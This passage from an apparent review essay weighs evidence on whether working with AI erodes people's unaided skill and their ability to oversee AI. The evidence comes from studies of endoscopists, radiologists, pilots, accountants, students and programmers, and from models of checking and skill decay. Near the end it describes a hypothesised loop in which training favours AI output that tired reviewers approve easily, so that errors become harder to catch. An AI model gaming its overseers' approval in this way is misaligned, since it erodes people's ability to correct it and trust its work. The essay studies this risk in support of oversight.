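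These doctors were also still learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time even without AI. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, so it cannot show whether AI slowed these doctors' learning.

For experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Its estimate differs from the Polish one by about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could account for much of the apparent contradiction. The two studies also counted different things, which could account for some of it.

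### Doctors who learned with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined never-skilling by comparing the later work of doctors who had trained with and without detection software. Those who had trained with it had a detection rate 5.3 points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the camera. At first glance, training with AI seems to have made them better at the procedure.

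The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. If each doctor did about 1,000 colonoscopies, and 5 percent of the variation in results comes from differences between doctors, then by the formula for clustered samples the 6,000 procedures give only about as much information as 120 independent ones. The reported interval, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, would then be far too narrow. One unusually careful doctor in the AI-trained group could have produced the difference. The researchers call the later performance "independent", which may mean unsupervised rather than without AI. If the doctors were still using the software, their results are weak evidence about unaided skill.

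### How the designs could produce the disagreement

| Study | Doctors | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | Work without AI before it arrived, and on AI-free days soon after | Adenoma detection fell by 6.0 points |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | The trend over three years in rooms without AI | High detectors improved, low detectors did not change |
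| Pedersen and colleagues | 13, of whom 7 inexperienced | Work before AI and after its removal | No significant change in detection of polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6, newly trained | Doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it | Adenoma detection 5.3 points higher after AI training |

Okumura's team writes in its reply to Henry and East that these studies, including a 2025 retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues, differ too much in period, population and method to support definite conclusions. Nobody appears to have published a pooled analysis, and an average of such different comparisons would be hard to interpret.

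Timing is one plausible reason for the different results. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could have missed a temporary harm because it averaged results over the whole final phase. A slump in a doctor's first 20 colonoscopies without AI, which matter most to a hospital worried about a sudden outage, would barely show in an average over 200.

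The size of the growths may also matter. Detection software mainly helps doctors find small adenomas, so a doctor who had come to depend on it would be most likely to miss those. The Polish detection rate included them, while the Norwegian measure left out everything under 5 millimetres. A loss confined to small growths would fit the fall in the Polish detection rate, the unchanged number of advanced adenomas and the Norwegian result. It would also be less dangerous for patients, though it would still be a loss of skill.

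The doctors may also have relied on the AI to different degrees. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Those in mid-career mostly searched for themselves and used the software as a backup. Most of the late-career doctors found the false alarms so distracting that they stopped using it. Thirteen interviews cannot establish how common these patterns are, but they suggest that experienced doctors in Norway neither improved with the AI nor got worse without it because they may have ignored it and so never come to depend on it. In Poland, the trial's equipment switched the AI on automatically, so experienced doctors who might have left it off saw its boxes anyway.

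Early-career doctors are therefore the most important group to monitor, but the evidence on them is the most limited. It comes from seven doctors in Norway and six in the training study.

### Radiology and other specialties

There is very little evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, including their unaided performance after exposure to AI, and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Sánchez alone chose the sources and did not include the Japanese or Norwegian studies, so the review could also have missed work in radiology or pathology. Still, no well-known field study in either specialty has compared the same doctors' unaided work before and after they adopted AI.

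Radiology has large trials of performance with AI in use. Sánchez reviews a Swedish mammography trial that randomised about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading by two radiologists. The trial did not examine whether radiologists read mammograms worse without AI after years of using it.

Smaller experiments show that AI can change how radiologists search while they are using it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent with the AI. Because the same people read the same cases both ways, the drop suggests that they had the skill but did not use it when they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite another mammography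 experiment in which detection declined when readers merely expected AI support. Both findings fit a change in attention, and neither shows that the readers had lost skill.

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) reports a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, who expressed substantial concern about losing procedural skills. Few of them had much access to AI yet, so their answers are predictions.

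### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

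Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that people may keep such skills by following what the automation does, even if they don't do the work themselves. But this is a correlation among only 16 pilots, and the researchers had no earlier scores for them, so some may never have been good at these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that hand-flying skills can fade. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using basic instruments, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

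The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because a pilot can satisfy an examiner and still fly less precisely than a colleague who lands every day. The larger study is strong evidence that practice maintains skill, but weaker evidence that automation caused the gap between short-haul and long-haul pilots. Short-haul pilots use automation too, and long-haul pilots would land less often even without an autopilot. The two groups may also differ in age and fatigue.

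### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, a case study by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), describes the accountants mentioned at the start, who had forgotten routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. Their job is closer to most office uses of AI than flying a plane is. The software handled the accounting for fixed assets such as buildings and machines, and the gaps in the staff's knowledge surfaced only when the company stopped using it.

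A case study of this kind can show that such a loss happens, but not how common or how large it is. Nobody had tested the accountants before they began to use the software. Staff also come and go over a decade, so some of what looked like forgetting may instead reflect later hires who never learned the skills. The case is valuable for its length. The colonoscopy studies followed doctors for a few months to three years, and a loss that takes ten years to build up would hardly have begun to show in that time.

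### What carries over to AI

The pilots' results suggest that seniority does little to protect against loss of skill. If recent practice matters more than total experience, a company cannot assume that 20 years of checking work unaided means its most senior reviewers can still do it, and would need to know when they last did.

Doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies kept doing some procedures without AI throughout, on alternate days or in other rooms, which is roughly the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended. Their results may therefore have little bearing on a clinic that leaves the software on all the time. The Norwegian doctors worked in conditions closer to that, but for months rather than years.

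Airlines must also keep their pilots in practice, and examiners test them regularly. Few employers require anything similar of people who use AI to write code or review contracts. If pilots lose precision despite these rules, workers without such rules could lose more, though it is uncertain whether their skills fade in a similar way. Keeping an aircraft on a glide path is a physical skill, unlike judging whether a contract omits a necessary clause, so the mental tasks in the simulator are a better guide to how these workers' skills might fade. Those were the tasks the pilots struggled with.

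The accountants knew at once that they had lost their software. When an endoscopist's AI fails to mark a growth, the screen looks the same as when there is nothing to find, so the endoscopist has no cue to search harder. Evidence from people who lost a tool outright can show what they can do when they know they are on their own, but most AI errors will reach them in a less favourable situation, with no sign that the tool has failed.

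## Evidence from experiments and surveys of AI users

Most of the studies of doctors, pilots and accountants could not rule out other causes, because people were not randomly assigned to use the technology. Several experiments have now randomly assigned people to use generative AI or not, then tested everyone without it. These experiments give firmer evidence about cause, but over a much shorter time. In most, people used AI for a few hours at most, and few retested anyone days or weeks later.

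### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct result. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

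People who had used the AI solved fewer of these three problems and skipped more. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The first experiment had a serious flaw. It excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where weak participants could get their answers from the AI. The experiment therefore compared the stronger three-quarters of the control group with nearly all of the AI group.

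In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test on easy fractions, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. The control group also had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and it was removed at the same point as the AI. With these corrections, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The third experiment tested reading comprehension.

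| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

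Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap between it and the control group in each experiment. The rest comes from wrong answers. The AI group may have put less effort into those problems too, or may have learned less beforehand. People get better at fractions with practice, and the control group had just worked through a series of fraction problems unaided, seeing the correct solution after each mistake. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so repeating the experiment with pay for correct answers would help separate low effort from missed learning.

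Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither idea. They also ended minutes after participants lost access to the AI, so the effect might fade within an hour or last for weeks.

### Failing to learn new material

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group practised without AI.

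During practice, pupils with the open chatbot got grades 48 percent higher than pupils without AI, and those with the guided tutor got grades 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the open chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the guided tutor showed no detectable loss.

The AI tutor more than doubled pupils' practice grades but, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, produced no detectable gain in what they could do alone. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

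Professionals can also miss out on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

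The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme Shen was part of. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people in the control group ran out of time, so the control group did better on the quiz despite completing slightly less of the work.

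The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to identify and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them. This gap is the most relevant result for oversight in any of these experiments, but it is less certain than the overall result because the researchers had not planned to compare question types. The quiz also has only one score for debugging, without separate rates for hits and false alarms.

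With 26 people in each group, even the estimate of the overall effect is imprecise. It is 0.74 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2, a modest loss, to about 1.3, a very large one.

The study took unusual care to keep its control group from using AI. In its first pilot, 35 percent of that group used AI despite being told not to, and explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25 percent. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. By contrast, in the experiments on fractions and reading, Liu and colleagues simply asked the control group not to use AI. Any control participants who secretly used a chatbot from the start would still have had it for the final problems, which could make the harm look larger than it was.

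*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who did not. Immediately after coding, 85 percent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of the AI users. At the later test, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. Recalling a line of code is a minor skill, but people who don't remember what they submitted will probably find it harder to notice later that something in it is wrong. On one task, the students without AI also worked for nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so some of the difference in recall may reflect the AI users spending less time with the code.

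These losses can last for weeks. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Better work without new knowledge

In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, randomly assigned almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to one of two kinds of training. One group learned to use ChatGPT for technical problems, while the other learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Each person then attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. Most of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.

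Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well.

Most of these people had little data science skill to lose, so this result doesn't show a loss of skill. It also doesn't show that the ChatGPT users learned nothing. The control group worked on the same problems with other study aids, so both groups may have learned a little, and a five-question test could miss small gains. Only 487 of the consultants finished both tasks, though the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

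The trial also tested whether consultants could identify the AI's limits. They estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven problems, such as choosing the next move in tic-tac-toe or splitting a bill between people who had bought different things. GPT-4 could solve three of the seven. Before the experiment, the ChatGPT and control groups were about equally confident in its answers to similar problems. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 10 points more confident than the control group about each of the four problems GPT-4 could not solve. The groups did not differ on two of the three it could solve.

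After using ChatGPT, the consultants became more confident in it mainly on problems where that confidence was misplaced. General enthusiasm should have raised their confidence on every problem, so this pattern suggests that they had become worse at telling what the AI could do from what it could not. Seven problems are a narrow basis for this conclusion, and the consultants were predicting the AI's performance, not checking its answers. But people often decide what to check by guessing where the AI is likely to fail, so a wrong guess can leave an error unchecked.

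More encouragingly, the group with ChatGPT in the same trial did better on the statistics task, part of which involved dealing with faulty AI output, including an analysis plan with mistakes in it. The published score doesn't separate this part from the rest, but the result suggests that AI can help inexperienced people check AI output, as long as they can still use the AI.

AI can also mislead people while they are using it. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which AI improved speed and quality on 18 consulting tasks within its abilities. On one problem the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, people with AI were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer. This looks like automation bias, since there was no sign that anyone had lost professional knowledge.

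Large gains that disappear when the AI is removed have also been found in games. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a game with AI help and finished a round holding 27.3 of 64 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for 100 people without help. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage. Among the AI users, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Heavy reliance may have prevented learning. But the same correlation would appear if the weakest players relied on the AI most and so gained most from it, even if using the AI changed no one's skill.

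### People who learned from AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI improved what people could later do alone. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in some supervised computer rooms could use any AI tool as well as ordinary sources, while those in the others had only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and returned about a week later for another test and an unaided essay.

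Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the control group averaged 56.3 percent. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, or about a third of a question. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. About 70 percent of the students with access used AI. If access affected only those students, their average gain on the first test was about 10 points.

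The researchers watched the students and logged their chats, so secret AI use is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain is small, though, and is in factual and conceptual knowledge of a new topic. A student who can explain gene editing after half an hour with a chatbot may not have learned to find a mistake in an AI-written report about it.

Workers can also learn from AI. The customer-support agents mentioned earlier, who kept some of their extra speed during outages, were part of a field study of 5,172 people by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Tsipursky reports that an assistant that suggested replies during live chats raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent, and by more among newer and less skilled agents. The less experienced agents also began to communicate more like the best ones. The study followed one company's rollout and did not assign AI at random for long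 enough to test lasting skill, so its evidence is weaker than that from the trials, but unlike most of the trials, it followed people doing their real jobs.

Other results are mixed or close to zero. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* tested adults on a follow-up exercise after taking the AI away, and found modest gains among those with less education and no sign of harm in either education group. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no loss of skill and no learning that carried over.

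### What separates harmful from harmless use

The most plausible explanation for these differences is that AI does harm when it takes over the part of a task that people learn from. People learn fractions by working through the steps, which the chatbot let them skip. Engineers learn to debug by getting stuck, and those with AI got stuck less often. The undergraduates mainly used AI to explain concepts. They spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which probably prepared them better for a test of knowledge. The support agents still had to handle each conversation and saw how the customer reacted to what they wrote.

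Within each experiment, people who relied on AI to do the work tended to do worse afterwards. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of their AI users into six patterns of use. The 12 people in the three patterns that relied heavily on AI to write or fix code averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The other 12, who asked for explanations or solved most problems themselves, averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the control group. Among the undergraduates, those who had AI write their essays lost their advantage within a week, although the reported percentages imply that there were only about seven of them.

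However, people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for explanations may be more able or more motivated to begin with. The fraction experiment suggests that this matters. Thirty-seven people in the AI group said they had not used the AI at all, and most of them had never sent it a message. They later solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group. Since the AI is unlikely to have improved their skills if they ignored it, they were probably stronger or more determined from the start. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and would not have revealed much. People who asked the AI for every answer may likewise have been unusually weak from the start.

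The comparison between the open chatbot and the guided tutor is much better evidence, because the school experiment assigned pupils to one or the other. It shows that the design of a tool can change what people learn, but not which feature helped, since the tutor both withheld solutions and supplied hints from teachers. More generally, Fan points out that three of the experiments reviewed there randomised the kind of help people got, but none randomised who did the thinking. The two can differ, because pupils can read hints passively, and someone with a chatbot that gives full answers can still work out their own answer first.

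Two of the trials that Fan reviews suggest that doing more of the work may not be enough without guidance. In one, with 968 people, participants practised empathetic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them, and most of the measured skills improved by nearly a full standard deviation. In the other, with 329 people, feedback that told students what to change led to far more revisions than prompts that only asked them to reflect. Beginners who get only questions may not know what to do with them, so withholding answers can go too far.

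The studies also differ in whether AI saved time. The undergraduates had a fixed period to study and spent about as long on it with AI as without. Many of the programming students finished sooner with AI and stopped. An employer who uses AI to raise everyone's quota will probably get a result closer to that of the programming students, even if the tool explains things well.

Experience has no consistent effect. Senior lawyers gained but junior ones did not, while among the support agents the newer ones gained most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice showed stronger signs of AI reliance improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so perhaps only people who keep practising without it qualify. The finding is also observational,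 and because Codeforces does not enforce limits on AI use, users' measured progress may partly reflect AI help.

Researchers could test the explanation more directly by giving everyone the same AI and randomly assigning instructions about how to use it. One group would write down an answer before seeing the AI's, and the other would see the AI's answer first. Researchers could then check the logs to see who followed the instructions. The same experiment would be valuable with AI agents, since most of the studies so far used chat assistants built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin predict that agents will reduce learning more, which fits the rest of the evidence. Their reason is that some of their participants had to think hard about the task just to phrase a question, and an agent needs fewer questions.

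### What people report about themselves

Surveys cover the everyday work that short experiments leave out. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described more than 900 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task. Participants also described a shift from doing tasks to overseeing them.

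The headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) goes well beyond the survey's data, because the survey did not test anyone's skills before or after they used AI. Someone who thinks less about a routine email because the AI handles it well may be making a sensible decision and may still be able to think critically about a contract. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought anyway. The 900 examples are also not independent observations, because they came from 319 people.

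The survey still gives some support to the argument's first premise, that using AI reduces practice, because people who think less about an AI's work get less practice at judging it.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. But the study had no control group, and its three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, with some people leaving and others joining between rounds. With samples this small, a few newcomers who already used AI daily could account for much of the rise.

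This study scored people's answers to four mathematical problems. Accuracy was 95 percent on the easiest problem and 48 percent on the hardest, where people's confidence that they were right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. These figures compare problems of different difficulty, so they don't show a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure unaided skill. They do suggest that people using AI can be badly overconfident about hard problems. But the study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether AI made people more overconfident.

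Some of the experiments let us compare people's self-assessments with their test results. The engineers who worked without AI reported learning more than the AI group did, and the test showed that they had. The undergraduates who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect. The Turkish pupils overestimated what they had learned. Self-reports therefore have some value, but an employer who asks staff whether AI has weakened their skills has no way to know which of these groups the staff resemble.

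### What each study shows

None of these studies shows the loss of an established skill. The experiments on fractions and reading were far too short to detect such a loss. In the other experiments that found harm, people were learning something new, and finding out what happens to experts would require a longer trial. Very few of the studies tested whether people could find errors.

| Study | When people worked without AI | What it shows | Did it test error detection? |
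|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Immediately afterwards | Short-term drop in performance, and more giving up in two of three experiments | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | In an exam after practice | Failure to learn with an open chatbot, none detected with a guided tutor | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Immediately afterwards | Failure to learn | Yes, in debugging questions without AI |
| Barcaui | 45 days later | Failure to learn or remember | No |
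| Wiles and colleagues | Immediately afterwards | No difference in knowledge, and worse judgement of what AI can do | Partly, with ChatGPT available |
| Contractor and Reyes | Immediately and a week later | Small gain in knowledge | No |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | In a follow-up exercise | Modest short-term gain for people with less education, no harm detected | No |
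| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | During outages | Some gains in speed kept | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Never | Reported effort only | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Never | Reported confidence, and accuracy with AI allowed | No, only confidence in checking |

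## Whether weaker unaided skill means weaker oversight

Most of the evidence so far is about how well people do a task without AI. The conclusion that their oversight has also weakened depends on the argument's last two premises, that oversight requires unaided skill and that nothing else makes up for its loss.

How strongly weaker unaided skill suggests weaker oversight depends on the job. An endoscopist uses the same ability to find growths without the software as she does to notice growths the software has missed, so if she gets worse at one, she has very probably got worse at the other. But a programmer who gets slower at writing code hasn't necessarily got worse at spotting faults in someone else's, because writing and reviewing are different tasks.

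### Learning to judge work by doing it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need solid knowledge of a field to take over when automation fails, and that those who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never acquire it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) makes a similar argument about junior lawyers, who learn how contracts work by drafting them, making mistakes and revising. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) applies it to freelancers. Time a writer spends correcting AI drafts replaces the writing practice that built her skill, even though catching mistakes in fluent text also takes skill.

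None of these papers tested whether people who stop producing work get worse at checking it. The closest experimental evidence is Shen and Tamkin's finding that engineers who learned a programming library with AI did worse on debugging questions. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. The drop was smaller among more experienced radiologists, which suggests that expertise partly protects against a machine's mistakes. But their accuracy still fell, so skill isn't enough for good oversight, even if it is necessary.

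Self-reports add little evidence on this question. In the last round of Hümmer and colleagues' German survey, 63.6 percent of respondents were confident they could solve complex problems alone, and 59.1 percent were confident they could verify AI's help with them. The researchers interpret their results as a sign of eroding skill. But with 23 participants, the gap between those figures amounts to about one person, and neither figure measures whether anyone would have caught an error.

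### When checking is easier than producing

Checking can take much less skill than doing the work. Suppose an AI gives x = 3 as a solution to x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0. Finding a solution takes some algebra, but confirming this one takes only arithmetic, since substituting 3 gives 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0.

In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) calls such checks "bounded" and contrasts them with "unbounded" ones that no quick substitution can settle, such as deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model for a growing population. Osano argues that unbounded checks take about as much competence as the work itself, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. As evidence, Osano cites research in which undergraduates judged whether purported proofs were valid. Their accuracy could be poor, and some relied on surface features such as format and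 the use of symbols.

Many tasks need both kinds of check. The equation above also has the solutions 1 and 2, so someone who only confirmed that x = 3 works would not notice that the answer was incomplete. People can also substitute an easy check for a harder judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, which is safe only if the tests cover everything that matters.

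So the third premise is weak for errors that a bounded check would reveal and much more plausible for the rest. To test this, researchers could randomly assign trainees to spend the same number of hours either doing the work or checking finished work, with feedback on the errors they missed. Both groups would then look for planted errors of both kinds. If the trainees who only checked work caught as many of the errors that a bounded check would miss as the other group did, people could learn to oversee work without learning to produce it. Employers could then keep oversight strong by giving staff practice at checking, even if AI did all the production.

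### Absolute and relative decline

Oversight can also weaken while a reviewer's skill stays the same, because the AI improves and its remaining errors become harder to see. This is a relative decline. In an absolute decline, the reviewer catches fewer errors of the same difficulty than she used to. The World Economic Forum essay argues that each jump in AI capability causes both, because it raises the standard an overseer has to meet and takes away the practice that would help her meet it.

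The essay's figures for GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, show how far a relative decline could go. Human experts get about 65 percent right. The best model got 39 percent in late 2023, and the best in 2026 gets about 94 percent. Suppose an expert checks 100 of the AI's answers by solving each question herself and replacing any answer that differs from hers. Assume she is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is.

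| | AI's correct answers | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 39 | 40 | 14 | 65 |
| 2026 | 94 | 4 | 33 | 65 |

Her skill hasn't changed, but her corrections have gone from very useful to harmful. She could do better by looking for a flaw in the AI's reasoning and overruling it only when she found one. That is a different skill from answering the question, and GPQA scores don't measure it.

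To separate the two kinds of decline, an organisation would have to keep errors made by its older AI systems and test the same reviewers on old and new ones. The results might look like this, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent throughout:

| | Errors typical of the 2024 system | Errors typical of the 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers tested in 2024 | d′ 1.65 (50% caught) | Did not exist yet |
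| The same reviewers tested in 2026 | d′ 1.45 (42% caught) | d′ 1.00 (26% caught) |

The fall of 0.20 on the old errors is an absolute decline. The further gap of 0.45 suggests a relative one, but part of it could be due to the reviewers' lack of practice with the new kind of error. If experts who had kept working without AI took the same tests and also scored 0.45 lower on the new errors, those errors would be harder for everyone.

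A better AI makes fewer errors, so fewer may get through even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them, as with the low-prevalence effect. The decline in the share caught becomes dangerous if the remaining errors are more serious, or if managers trust the better AI and its human reviewer with riskier work than before.

Training could make an AI's errors harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours output that is easy to approve. They present this as a risk but don't show that it happens. Researchers could test for it by comparing how often fresh, independent experts catch errors in successive versions of a model.

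### Why an organisation might let skill decline

The fourth premise, that nothing makes up for lost skill, depends on what organisations choose to pay for. Gan and Gan model an organisation that knows skill will fade without practice and still decides to keep less of it. It checks work using three sources of evidence: what anyone would notice, the trained skill of its staff, and an automated checker that sometimes fails. In units of d′², the three add up, and at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

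share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Φ converts a point on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it, so it reverses the function z used earlier. The result comes from the diminishing returns that the square root produces. This table shows the benefit the formula gives for raising skill from 2 to 3 with each of the three checkers in Gan and Gan's illustration.

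| Checker | Caught with skill of 2 | Caught with skill of 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, during an outage | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| Less informative | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Intermediate | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 points |
| More informative | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

In the illustration, a working checker has a 3 percent chance of failing in the next period. Counting only that period, the extra skill adds about 7.6 points on average with the weakest checker (0.97 × 7.5 + 0.03 × 12) but only about 0.5 with the strongest. Practice slows the work equally in both cases, because staff do it by hand instead of using automation. The organisation with the strongest checker therefore provides less practice.

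Gan and Gan's full model counts the value of skill in all later periods too. It gives these results after the checker has worked for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Caught with checker on | Caught when outage starts | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
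| More informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These simulated figures are based on a 15 percent loss of skill per period, a one-period delay before new training takes effect, and the same error rate whether or not the checker is working. If a faulty update both disabled the checker and introduced errors, the organisation's skill would fall even further short of what it needed.

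The most important assumption is that human skill helps catch errors while the checker is on. If people mattered only during outages, improving the checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable, and the mechanism would no longer work. The skill in the model is also skill at checking, so the model assumes the third premise and provides no evidence for it.

The result can also fail when a tool makes expertise more valuable, for instance by producing readings that only an expert can interpret. A strict limit on false alarms can have a similar effect. Reviewers then need strong evidence to flag anything, and a little skill or a weak checker alone rarely provides enough, though the two together might. In the model, this effect can occur only when the permitted false-alarm rate is below about 2.3 percent and people and checker together catch fewer than half of the errors, so it does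 not occur with a good checker. The result could also fail if cheap and effective training replaced the lost practice.

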